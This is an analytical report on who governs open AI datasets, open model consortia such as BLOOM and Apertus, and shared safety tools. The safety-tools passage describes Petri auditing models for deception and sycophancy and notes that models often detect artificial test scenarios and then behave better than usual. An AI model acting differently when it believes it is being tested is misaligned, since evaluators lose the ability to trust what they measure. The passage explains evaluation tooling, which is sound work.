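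The workshop also let any three people fluent in a language add it to the collection if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing. But 38 percent of ROOTS came from OSCAR, a processed web crawl, and the people who wrote that text took no part in these decisions. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) say in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* that the team included the crawl partly so that others could fairly compare BLOOM with earlier models. They admit a tension with their values, since it was "next to impossible" to identify the individual writers and ask for their consent.

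Handling complaints was the weakest part of BigScience's governance of the ROOTS dataset. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes a search engine that shows passages of up to 128 words from ROOTS and lets anyone flag a passage that infringes their privacy or copyright. This was a good way to report problems, but the governance structure had operated only while the workshop lasted, and no lasting body was responsible for fixing them. The flags were mainly material for future research, and the team could use them for removals only if a later project took up the same hosts and agreements.

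### Opting out of The Stack

BigCode, a successor to BigScience led by Hugging Face and the business-software company ServiceNow, tried a simpler approach. It collected program code from GitHub, a site where programmers keep their projects in folders called repositories, and published 6.4 terabytes of it as The Stack. The code had permissive licences, but many programmers had chosen them before anyone trained language models on code, so BigCode let repository owners withdraw their code.

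According to *The Stack* (2022), owners who wanted their code removed from the dataset originally had to fill in a form, accept an invitation to a private repository and post a request there. BigCode later reduced this to two clicks for people already logged in to GitHub. A tool called "Am I in The Stack" showed owners whether the dataset contained their code. BigCode checked each request by matching GitHub usernames.

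Few people used the opt-out process in the early months. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that nine people had asked to opt out by 31 October 2022. BigCode removed 138 of their 299 repositories; the other 161 were not in The Stack because they had no permissive licence. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023) report in *The BigCode Project Governance Card* that 44 people had opted out by the time BigCode prepared the data for its larger StarCoder model. Users had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by 3 May 2023. The number of opt-out requests on GitHub later passed 1,700.

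A low number of opt-outs is weak evidence of consent, because people who have never heard of a dataset can't opt out of it. BigCode sought better evidence through interviews and workshops with 50 people, none of whom wanted to opt out, although they valued having the choice. But these were mostly research scientists, engineers and community managers from North America and Europe, and they knew about the project because BigCode had approached them. Some people who did opt out said that BigCode should have asked them first, or that using their code without payment was unfair. Others were embarrassed by the quality of their code or had left personal information in it.

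Programmers also disagree about whether a licence already counts as consent. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a discussion on the NixOS software project's forum, one participant argued that the widely used MIT licence was written to permit exactly this kind of use. Another objected that BigCode left it to the dataset's users to honour the licence terms.

The opt-out has other gaps because it applies only to individual repositories, as *StarCoder* (2023) notes. Withdrawing a project doesn't remove copies that other people have lawfully made in their own repositories, and contributors who don't own the project cannot withdraw their contributions.

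Owners also have to wait for the next version. BigCode planned to remove flagged code every three months, but that pace did not last. Its terms required users to replace their copies with the latest usable version. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint posted on Hugging Face, the programmer arborelia reports that version 2.1 had dropped her repositories while the site was still distributing version 2.0.1, which contained them. She adds that BigCode trained its StarCoder2 model on the older version. This is one person's account, but it points to a weakness in a duty to update, which does little good if the steward keeps supplying the old files.

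A team at Hugging Face, rather than the BigCode collaboration, released the third version in 2026. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the dataset had gone years without an update. The new training set covers 173 million repositories and includes files for which the software found no licence. Hugging Face promises to apply opt-outs before each patch release, but the dataset's description no longer mentions a duty to replace old copies, which Hugging Face had included in the terms for version 2.

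Programmers had no vote on these changes. A steering committee led jointly by one person from each company governed BigCode. Anyone with a professional research background could apply to join its working groups, but owning code in The Stack gave programmers only the right to withdraw it.

### Following one removal request

Suppose an essayist asks for her 40 essays to be removed from a corpus of ten million documents after 500 users have copied it and three developers have each trained a model on it.

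The steward first checks that the essayist wrote the essays, then searches for them. It finds the 40 originals and 12 copies that other people had posted elsewhere. It deletes all 52 from the master copy, stops distributing the old version and records a digital fingerprint of each essay so that the next crawl does not bring it back. The steward can do all this. It may want to keep one sealed copy of the old version so that researchers can check earlier results, but then it has to tell the essayist about it.

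The steward can hold the 500 users only to terms they accepted. Suppose that 450 of them accepted terms like BigCode's and left an email address, while 50 downloaded the corpus from another site that had dropped the terms. The steward writes to the 450, of whom 300 confirm that they have switched to the new version and 100 do not answer. The other 50 messages bounce. This means 200 users may still have the essays. The steward could refuse future versions to the 100 who did not answer, or even sue them, but a lawsuit over 40 essays would rarely be worth the cost. The steward has no contract with the 50 who used the other site.

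Copyright may not help the essayist either if she published under a Creative Commons licence, because she cannot revoke it for people who already have copies and follow its terms. They would not have to delete the essays unless they had separately promised the steward that they would. However, if the essays contain personal information, European data-protection law may give her a right to erasure against anyone who holds them, whether or not they made such a promise.

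The three models are harder to deal with. The first developer plans to train a new version next year, and a contract can require it to use the updated corpus. The second offers its model only through an interface. It can block answers that repeat long passages from the essays, but the essays still influence the weights. Retraining the model without the essays, which are 0.0004 percent of the documents, might cost $2 million. The third developer has published its weights, so even retraining would not change the copies already downloaded.

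A steward can prepare for such requests by collecting users' contact details and requiring them to record which version they trained on and to pass the terms on. It could also keep the corpus in a secure environment like Findata's, so that it wouldn't have to track down 500 copies. But a model trained there could still contain traces of the essays, so the steward would need a rule about which models users may take out.

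### Indigenous data and community licences

A removal request protects one person, but a language or a traditional story belongs to many people, and one speaker's consent does not cover the others. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance has adopted the CARE principles, which address this problem. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles complement FAIR, a widely used standard under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset could fully meet the FAIR standard even if the people it describes had no say in its use.

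Te Hiku Media, a Māori nonprofit in New Zealand, collected voice recordings from Māori speakers and used them to build language tools. Its Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship, treats the organisation as a guardian of the data and requires benefits to flow back to the community. Te Hiku Media says that by simply open-sourcing its data, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

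The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) is an attempt to put this kind of reciprocity into a standard licence that others can adopt. The legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed it with colleagues, in consultation with African language communities. Tarkowski explains that they were responding to a problem with ordinary open licences, which give a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company the same recordings on the same terms. The company already has the computing power and staff to use them, and can sell a product before local developers have finished theirs.

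The NOODL licence requires everyone to give credit and to share adaptations on the same terms. Users in developing countries, defined as those the World Bank does not classify as high-income, have no further obligations. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider specifies. This can be money, access to computing power, training for local researchers or a role in developing the system. The licence doesn't forbid commercial use. Because the benefit is due before use begins, the provider does not have to prove later that a model counts as an adaptation of the dataset.

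By April 2026, NOODL covered only one dataset, the DhoNam collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University led the work. Her team held workshops where people who had helped create the dataset designed the rules for sharing it and chose the licence.

The licence distinguishes between rich and developing countries, and the World Bank does not classify China as high-income, so Chinese AI companies can use the recordings on the same terms as the researcher in Nairobi. Lelapa AI, an African research lab, wrote a variant, the Esethu licence, that distinguishes instead between use in Africa and use anywhere else. That solves this problem, but it also puts a university in Bolivia in the same category as Google. A test based on a user's revenue or computing budget would fit the designers' argument better than either distinction,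 though it would be harder to check.

It is also unclear how a provider would find out that a company had used the recordings without offering anything in return, or how it would afford to sue. Tarkowski acknowledges these problems and the lack of worked examples of benefits. He is broadly sympathetic to the licence, and Mozilla, which supported the licence's development, commissioned his report. So far there is no published evidence of what the licence has brought back to Dholuo speakers.

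### Open Future's six principles

Open Future, the European think tank where Tarkowski and Warso work, proposes six principles for governing datasets as commons. The table compares each principle with the cases above.

| Principle | How the cases measure up |
|---|---|
| Share as much as possible, with necessary restrictions | BigScience split ROOTS into parts that it could and could not distribute. Harvard restricts books that have no copyright. |
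| Document the data openly | BigScience and BigCode both did this well, with search tools that anyone could use. |
| Respect the choices of data subjects and creators | Common Voice records only volunteers. The Stack lets owners leave. BigScience could not ask the authors of its web crawl. |
| Protect the commons, including by returning value to it | NOODL and the Kaitiakitanga Licence require a return, but NOODL's has yet to prove itself. |
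| Ensure quality | BigScience had fluent speakers adjust the filters for each language. The Stack's software masks personal information but misses some. |
| Establish a trusted institution and involve the community | Te Hiku Media does both. BigScience's structure ended with the workshop, and two companies led BigCode. |

The principles are a useful checklist, but they don't settle many disputes. Harvard and EleutherAI could both claim to share as much as possible with only the necessary restrictions, although only one of them gates access. The result depends on who decides which restrictions are necessary, and only the sixth principle addresses that. The principles can also conflict. Jernite and colleagues recognised that honouring removal requests is at odds with the openness that lets others repeat an experiment.

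Tarkowski and Warso cite BigScience and Common Voice as proof that people can build datasets as commons. The two projects do support that claim, but most removal requests and licence breaches come after release, when a short project may no longer have any staff. Open Future expects a trusted institution to monitor use and enforce licences, but its principles contain nothing like Ostrom's graduated sanctions. BigCode's experience suggests that enforcement is where a steward most needs guidance.

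### How far should contributors' control go?

People who supply data have a claim to some control over how it is used because they did the work and may suffer if others misuse it. They also know things a distant developer does not, such as which recordings contain sacred songs. A purely individual right to refuse would leave many of these concerns unaddressed, since a speaker who withdraws her own recording cannot stop a company from using her neighbours' recordings to imitate her dialect. This favours some form of collective control.

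A steward could not get individual permission from everyone whose work is in 173 million repositories, let alone in a general crawl of the web. Requiring it would force stewards to give up on large public datasets, while companies that keep their data private could carry on as before. Stewards can negotiate with a newspaper or an archive instead of each writer, as BigScience did with Le Monde, but a newspaper's permission is little evidence of what its journalists want. Prior consent does work for some purpose-built collections, such as Common Voice's 4,000 hours of speech. For published text with an open licence, a general permission with a working opt-out seems a reasonable compromise, but health records and private recordings need stronger safeguards than these.

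Collective control needs representatives, and they may have interests of their own. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* reports that Omino distinguishes between language communities, who preserve a language, and data communities, who create datasets in it. The two can disagree, for example if researchers want a quick release and elders want to keep some recordings private. NOODL does not resolve such conflicts. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes the "dataset provider" as simply the person or organisation that grants the rights. The designers expect the community to help decide what benefit to ask for, but the licence does not require it. Dholuo speakers had a say because Wanzare's team organised workshops.

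Defenders of community control can answer that somebody decides for the speakers under every arrangement. Okorie points out that funders of African datasets typically require release under CC0, a tool for waiving copyright, so a foundation's policy often determines what happens to the recordings before any speaker has heard of the policy. This is a good reason not to treat unrestricted release as neutral, but it does not show that a particular committee represents the community. A committee's claim to do so would be more credible if it held elections, published its minutes and let individuals withdraw their own recordings.

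Data licences can be harder on small researchers than on large companies. A large company has lawyers to negotiate access and can pay people to make new recordings if the talks fail. A doctoral student in Portugal, a high-income country, has neither option, yet NOODL places her in the same tier as the company. Incompatible licences add to the difficulty, and every new community licence risks making the problem worse. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) examines more than twenty families of datasets used for African languages. Material under a share-alike licence cannot go into the same published dataset as material under a non-commercial one, and a licence that forbids adaptations also rules out annotating the text or splitting it into tokens. In a language with only a handful of small datasets, losing the right to combine two of them may leave too little to train on.

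Providers can avoid some of the harm without giving up control. NOODL lets them choose what benefit to ask for in return, so they could ask a student only for a copy of her results and a company for computing time. If they published both offers in advance, the student wouldn't have to negotiate. Communities could also agree in advance to let researchers combine their datasets, which was one purpose of the licence categories in BigScience's plan. Someone would still have to maintain those categories as new licences appeared. BigScience had intended that job for a stewardship organisation, which it never fully established.

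## How can several institutions build and govern an open model?

BigScience ran out of time to set up its stewardship organisation, but it released its model, BLOOM, in July 2022. Hundreds of people from universities, companies and public bodies had worked on the model, which has 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. A group like this has to agree not only on data but also on who will provide the computer, decide what the model should be good at, approve its release and deal with its faults afterwards. Training also combines everyone's contributions into a single set of weights, from which nobody can separate them again.

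Two later projects, Apertus and OLMo, are fully open, while BLOOM falls short of that because BigScience could distribute fewer than half of the datasets behind it. Apertus comes from two Swiss technology universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). OLMo is run by an American nonprofit, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and shows that a model can be fully open without a consortium.

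| | BLOOM | Apertus 1.0 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2022 | September 2025 | November 2025 |
| Builders | BigScience, with over 1,200 registered participants | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, with other Swiss universities | Ai2 |
| Largest version | 176 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Training text | 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages | 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages | About 6 trillion tokens, mostly English |
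| Chips (GPUs) | 384 for three and a half months | Up to 4,096 for three months | Up to 1,024 |
| Licence for the weights | BigScience RAIL, with 13 forbidden uses | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes its model as the first fully open one trained at this scale. The model has fewer than half of BLOOM's parameters but was trained on over 200 tokens per parameter, compared with BLOOM's two. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so Apertus took about 16 times as much as BLOOM.

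### From the compute grant to the release

BLOOM began in late 2020, when Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face started talking to GENCI, the public body behind France's research supercomputers, and IDRIS, which runs one of them, Jean Zay. They soon settled on a language model with around 100 billion parameters (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, *BigScience*, 2022). GENCI approved an application for computing time that emphasised openness, inclusion and responsibility. Most participants joined after the project had committed to one very large language model.

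BigScience divided the work among 30 working groups and made decisions by consensus. Before a group went ahead, it had to address the concerns of people directly affected by the decision and people with relevant expertise. Reaching consensus took time, but the computer was available only for a fixed period. Ideally, the groups would have written the rules for data first, then looked for sources, then prepared and analysed the text. They did much of this at the same time so that the text would be ready for training. They adopted their ethical charter by questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for meetings but left less room to discuss individual points. BigScience finished the model using consensus, but the deadline shortened the deliberation.

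The modelling groups settled technical questions by training small models, with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, and comparing them on about 30 tasks. This is a fair way for a consortium to resolve disputes, because anyone can propose a design and see how it performs. But *BLOOM* acknowledges that results from a model with 1.3 billion parameters may not carry over to one more than a hundred times as large.

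While BLOOM was training, other researchers published evidence that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they used. A company with its own computers could have started again with a smaller model, but BigScience had a fixed grant and about 341 billion tokens of text, so it kept training the same model and repeated 25 billion of those tokens. A grant also has to cover much more than the final training run. The team estimated that this run caused only 37 percent of the project's computing emissions, and that trial runs and tests caused most of the rest.

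The Swiss project has a simpler structure. Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL lead it with Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich. CSCS, which runs the Alps supercomputer, is a partner. The largest model used 4,096 of Alps's 11,000 GPUs for three months, according to *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026).

The team trained the model on public web data but left out pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even if the pages had been crawled before the opt-out. This removed 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the non-English text. To keep the model from reproducing its training text word for word, the team used a training method that skips some tokens in every passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this worked even for passages that appeared 128 times in the training data.

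To shape the model's behaviour, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter and had several open-weight models judge Apertus's answers against it. Schlag presents the charter as the team's current view of how AI models ought to behave. The project's publications describe no formal role for users in this process. Garrido-Merchán lists BigScience among the institutions that govern models in common. That description fits BigScience better than Apertus because BigScience's contributors helped write its rules, though it applies only to the period before the workshop ended.

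Ownership of the finished weights is harder to establish. BLOOM's licence names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", a large group of people rather than a company or foundation. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that American copyright law largely doesn't protect weights. If they are right, control depends less on ownership than on who hosts the official copy, who holds the project's name and who can afford to train the next version.

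The projects also differ in who fixes faults. BigScience fine-tuned BLOOM to follow instructions and called the result BLOOMZ, but it never built a second BLOOM. Apertus has a standing team of engineers and researchers from the three institutions, which is responsible for regular updates, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. The team released version 1.5 in July 2026.

### Why weights are harder to share than software

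Thousands of people who have never met can improve the same free-software program. Each contributor changes a few lines, a maintainer reviews them, and a tool merges them with everyone else's changes. Institutions can't merge changes to a model's weights this way, because a training step adjusts nearly all of the weights slightly, and no separate part of the file contains the model's Yoruba or its arithmetic. If one university improves the Yoruba and another improves the arithmetic, the result is two models. If both started from the same model, the universities can average the weights, which sometimes works, but they have to test the result to see whether it kept both improvements.

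Institutions can combine their work more easily by sharing data and methods. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested their design by repeating part of the training of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, and found theirs 30 to 40 percent more efficient. They could make this comparison because Ai2 was open about how it trained the model. Apertus's training text also includes part of the Common Pile, according to Heise's *Apertus tested*.

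The difference from software matters most when members disagree. Suppose four universities have nine million GPU-hours, about three months on 4,096 GPUs, at $2 per GPU-hour. Three of them want to train on a large collection of forum posts, and the fourth objects because the posts contain people's private stories. In a software project, the fourth could fork the program (copy it and start an independent version) and delete the disputed part the same afternoon. With a model, it would have to repeat an $18 million training run. The members therefore need to vote before training starts, and the one that loses can hardly afford to leave.

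Published checkpoints make leaving a consortium cheaper. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and the Apertus team released its checkpoints along with scripts for rebuilding the data. If the forum posts were used only in the last tenth of training, the fourth university could resume from the checkpoint just before that for $1.8 million. Even this would take 900,000 GPU-hours, close to the 1.08 million that BLOOM's whole training run took. A consortium that expects a dispute could schedule the contested text last, although late text tends to influence a model more.

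Many disputes don't require a fork of this kind. Developers can largely set a model's tone and refusals through fine-tuning, which is far cheaper, so each member can make its own version. AI Singapore, working independently of the Swiss team, adapted Apertus to Southeast Asian languages for its SEA-LION project. A consortium only has to vote on what all the versions share, such as the main training text and the model's size.

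Whoever makes a separate version also has to maintain it. Apertus has more than a hundred derivatives, according to *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), a Swissinfo report. The owner of a forked program can often copy a security fix from the original, but the makers of a derivative based on Apertus 1.0 have to repeat their fine-tuning on version 1.5 to benefit from it.

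Corrections run into the same difficulty as the essayist's removal request, because a new version does not change the copies people already have. By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus over four million times. A new version may also keep what the old one learned. Hack Apertus, a series of events for developers, describes version 1.5 as continued training of 1.0, so the weights of 1.5 may still contain text from website owners who opted out after January 2025.

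BLOOM's licence is meant to preserve some control over copies of the model. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, and the licensor reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them offline, where BigScience cannot disable them. Henderson and Lemley add that nobody has a reliable way to stop people from modifying released weights for harmful purposes.

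A consortium cannot undo a release, though it can revise most of its other decisions in the next version. It could reasonably require a larger majority to approve a release, or give the weights to a few outside testers first and widen access in stages.

### A permissive licence and BLOOM's licence

Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, lets people use Apertus for any purpose, including commercial products. They must include the licence with any copies they share, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. BLOOM's source code has the same licence. BigScience (2022) wrote its own licence for the weights, the Responsible AI License (RAIL), which forbids 13 uses. Many of these would be wrong with any tool, such as exploiting children, harassing or impersonating others, and spreading falsehoods to cause harm. Other restrictions go further than most laws, banning the use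 of BLOOM to give medical advice, to publish text without disclosing that a machine wrote it, or to generate information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum procedures.

These bans would also cover useful work. The Swiss canton of Ticino translates administrative documents with Apertus, and its migration office benefits most. CSCS (2026) reports that EPFL researchers used Apertus as one of the foundations for MeditronFO, a framework for building medical models. BLOOM's licence would arguably forbid the migration office's translations and any medical advice from a MeditronFO model. In the Hugging Face discussion *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that the disclosure rule affects the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

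BigScience later adapted the licence for use with any model. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a post about this version, tells people with a harmless but forbidden use to ask the licensor for an exception. It isn't clear whom BLOOM's users should ask.

It is also unclear who could enforce the terms. A company might fine-tune a BigScience model, and one of its customers might use the new version to harass a journalist. Mitchell (2023), a lawyer who analysed the later licence in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, could not determine whether the journalist or BigScience could sue the customer, or whether the company had to take action. BLOOM's licence has the same wording in the relevant clauses. If copyright does not protect model weights, the licensor would have to rely mainly on contract law, which has the same limits here as it does for Harvard's terms for its public-domain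 books.

There is almost no evidence that developers enforce the terms on their models. Henderson and Lemley found that some companies had suspended accounts, but that no developer had sought damages or a court order against someone who broke its terms. Suspending an account does not stop someone from running a model on their own machine. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face. About 12 percent had licences that restrict how people may use them, compared with 62 percent under standard open-source licences. The paper supports such restrictions but calls the tools for checking compliance "severely lacking".

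People also often neglect the lighter requirements of permissive licences. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* cites a February 2026 audit that found that 95.8 percent of the models labelled "permissive" on Hugging Face lacked the required licence text.

Supporters of responsible-use licences expect them to work mainly as a deterrent. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) likewise describes them as tools for establishing norms rather than binding contracts. They probably influence organisations with lawyers. A hospital, for example, is unlikely to deploy a model whose licence forbids medical advice. But someone who wants to harass people won't read the licence, so the restrictions may have the most effect on the users who are least likely to misuse the model.

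One proposal is a licence that lets developers add restrictions after release, as new harms come to light. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) compares this kind of licence with RAILs. Such a licence would suit a group that can't foresee every misuse, but users would have to build on terms that might change, and someone would still have to be there to change them. Henderson and Lemley prefer to let legislation decide which uses are acceptable, because private terms can also suppress research and competition. A law against harassment applies to everyone, whichever copy of the model they have. For a consortium, a permissive licence and a careful decision about what to release seem better than a long list of prohibitions that nobody enforces.

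### How the newest versions compare

In 2022, BLOOM matched or beat OPT, a Meta model of the same size, on a set of English-language tests that gave the models one example of each task, although both did little better than chance on several. By late 2026, BLOOM is mainly of historical interest. It was trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, while Apertus 1.5 can take in up to 262,000 tokens at once.

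Like its predecessor, Apertus 1.5 comes in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It can interpret images and audio as well as text, and it is better at following instructions and using software tools. CSCS also announced Apertus Mini, 16 compact models for people with less powerful hardware.

Apertus 1.5 is still behind its competitors. In the project's own tests, the original 70-billion-parameter model scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus for translation, told Ibrahim that 1.5 had improved considerably but still trailed other open-weight models on multi-step tasks. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, found that it gave more useful answers than version 1.0 but was worse than commercial models at keeping to what its sources supported. Liip has not yet used it in a client project.

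Artificialy's head of language processing estimates that Apertus 1.0 was already about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The leading closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have improved a lot since then, and so have the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. An update that kept the same number of parameters is unlikely to have closed the gap. Developers outside consortia face the same difficulty. OLMo 3, for example, also dates from 2025 and has fewer than half as many parameters as Apertus.

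### Can a consortium replace company models?

Some users need to know what went into a model more than they need the highest benchmark scores. AI Singapore chose Apertus for one version of SEA-LION because its researchers wanted to know exactly which data the Swiss team had used and how it had trained the model. A company that publishes a model's weights but keeps its training data secret cannot give users this information.

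Other advantages are less specific to public projects. Ticino can translate sensitive files without a commercial provider, and Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus in its own newsroom. Both could do this with a company's open-weight model, but they would depend on the company for new versions, which it could stop publishing if its strategy changed.

Public projects also have more reason to serve small languages. About 40 percent of Apertus's training text is in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German, and Artificialy often prefers it for translating between Switzerland's national languages. But the number of languages in the training text is a poor measure of how many a model can use. Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages and fine-tuned in 149, and Schlag says it can hold a conversation in dozens. BLOOM's 46 languages included Swahili and Yoruba,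 but its translations between the two scored only about 1 out of 100. Yoruba made up 90 megabytes of the model's 1.6 terabytes of training text.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) concludes that Apertus has reduced Switzerland's dependence on foreign models and built expertise, without making the country fully self-sufficient. Alps runs on chips from Nvidia, an American company, and SATW's *Compliant by design* says Switzerland was lucky to buy them before the US government restricted exports. Tarkowski, in *A data pathway to building public AI*, counts dependence on Nvidia among the unavoidable limits of public computing. He argues that governments should tie computing time to public goals, but such conditions don't solve the problem of chip supply. His think tank, Open Future, asks whether Europe's planned "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, will subsidise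 the dependencies they are meant to reduce.

Even with the chips in place, computing time is scarce. Training Apertus occupied more than a third of Alps for three months, and SATW estimates that the electricity alone cost over a million francs. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledges that people disagree about this use of a public computer. The team wants version 2.0 to be up to ten times as large. If the computation grew in proportion, training would occupy all of Alps for about 11 months. Schlag expects the larger model to cost no more to run, which suggests a design that uses only some of the weights for each token. That design would also make training cheaper, but probably not by enough to make up for the largest companies' bigger budgets.

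Slow decision-making is a weaker objection. BigScience kept to its computing schedule despite having more than a thousand registered participants, and Apertus has only three leaders. A small leadership can decide quickly, but it gives users less say. Apertus's schedule has still slipped. In May 2026 Schlag expected version 2.0 later that year, but by September the roadmap listed it for 2027.

That delay worsens the problem of obsolescence, because a model that starts two years behind can fall further behind while its builders wait for computing time. Lavrovsky replies that Apertus was never meant to compete with ChatGPT and serves as a foundation for others to adapt. There is some evidence for this. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* reports that Current AI, which is raising money for public alternatives to commercial AI, chose Apertus for its first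 chatbot after an independent evaluation. Contributors built the chatbot in seven weeks. The code, data and trained researchers also remain useful after a model is outdated. SATW points out that few students elsewhere get to work on a modern language model.

Openness also reduces performance somewhat. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, who chose Apertus for its openness, says that truly open projects have to do without some data and that this affects what their models can do. More computing time wouldn't give them access to that data.

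Tarkowski wants public projects to produce a "capstone model", a state-of-the-art open model that others can adapt to their needs. BLOOM, Apertus and OLMo 3 all fall short of that in late 2026. For now, consortia can supply an alternative to commercial models for particular jobs, such as translating confidential documents and studying how training data affects a model, but not for demanding programming or work that an AI system has to carry out over many steps. A canton can, for example, use Apertus for its migration files and buy a commercial model for its software developers.

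## Who maintains and controls shared safety tools?

A canton that wants to use Apertus, or a commercial model, needs to find out how the model behaves before officials rely on it. It can use safety tools, which are software, models or tests that help people find, measure or reduce harmful behaviour by AI systems or their users. AI companies, online platforms and governments first built many of these tools for their own use, and several have since made theirs free for everyone. People who adopt such a tool depend on whoever decides what its next version will measure or block.

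### What the tools do

Suppose a small company runs a homework app for teenagers, with a chatbot tutor and a forum for pupils. It wants to choose a good model for the tutor and keep abuse out of the forum.

The company could compare three candidate models on the same 500 questions using Inspect, a test framework created by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. The company supplies the questions. Inspect sends them to each model, lets the model use software such as a calculator if the test calls for it, scores the answers and logs the results. According to AISI's *Inspect* website, the framework can also handle long conversations and use a second model to grade answers. A companion library, Inspect Evals, has ready-made tests of coding, mathematics, cybersecurity and other subjects.

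Fixed questions miss faults that appear only after a long exchange. Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, looks for them by having one model question another. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "play a pupil who believes that a teacher is sending him coded messages". An auditor model then plays the pupil, making up the details and responding to the AI tutor being tested. It can also simulate software for the tutor to use, or rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript for faults such as deception and sycophancy (pleasing users at the expense of accuracy), and the researcher reads the most worrying cases. A related tool, Bloom, tests one behaviour at a time by generating many scenarios and scoring each conversation from 1 to 10.

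The company has to judge the messages people post on the forum. An ordinary classifier learns its categories from thousands of labelled examples, so a new rule usually requires new examples and more training. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy along with each message and classifies whether the message breaks it. If the company bans the sale of homework answers in the morning, the model can apply the ban that afternoon. A forum for teachers could use the same weights with a different policy and get the opposite result for the same message.

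Two other programs help a platform act on such decisions. Osprey applies rules to events as they happen. For example, it could hold back messages from any account less than a day old that has written to 30 strangers. Coop gives human moderators a place to review reported content and decide what to do with it. The platform still has to write the rules and employ the moderators.

### Inspect and its outside contributors

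AISI published Inspect's code, so anyone can copy and change it. Outsiders can propose changes to the official version, but a maintainer has to accept them. Nobody has to approve additions published as separate Python packages, such as a new scoring method, so a university can add what it needs without persuading AISI that everyone else needs it too. This makes Inspect much easier to share than a model's weights.

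In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire credits Arcadia Impact, a British organisation, and Canada's Vector Institute with helping AISI set up the library of tests. Jay, who heads technology and standards for Inspect Evals, said in a forum comment that Arcadia Impact runs it under contract to AISI, with a different team from Inspect's. Volunteers write some of the tests in five-week groups, and the maintainers prioritise tests that are well established, hard enough to separate the leading models and comparable with published results. These criteria are sensible for a research library, but they favour tests that researchers already know.

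Outsiders therefore do much of the work while AISI pays for it. Manifund's funding appeal *Inspect Evals* listed an expected income of £53,000 for one September-to-November period, all from the AISI team that had funded the project from the start. If AISI didn't renew the contract, the tests would remain online, but someone else would have to repair them as models and software changed.

Some contributors have even less secure funding. Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect* sought donations for one more month of work by a programmer who had written an adapter that lets Inspect run tests made for another framework, Harbor. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluation tools, had based its own Harbor package on this code. An open licence allows this reuse but doesn't ensure that the original programmer can afford to continue.

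### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

Anthropic published Petri in October 2025 and transferred its development to Meridian Labs in May 2026. Version 3.0, announced at the same time, separated the auditor from the model under test so that users could modify each independently. It also integrated Bloom and introduced Dish, an add-on that runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software a model has in real use. This matters because models often detect that a scenario is artificial and may then behave better than usual.

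Anthropic compares the transfer to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, to the Linux Foundation. The foundation has many corporate members and published rules for running projects. The Petri announcement establishes that Meridian now leads development rather than Anthropic, but it doesn't identify Meridian's directors or funders, or explain who could replace the directors.

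The announcement also lists Inspect, which AISI created, among the tools that Petri joins at Meridian. One organisation can help to maintain a tool that another created, but Inspect and Petri are not wholly separate alternatives if both could suffer when Meridian runs short of money or makes a poor decision.

### ROOST's board, committee and model community

Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord founded Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit that launched in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding. ROOST and its partners have made three formerly proprietary products open source, including Osprey, which began as Discord's own software. They reasoned that small platforms often have to choose between buying expensive software and building their own.

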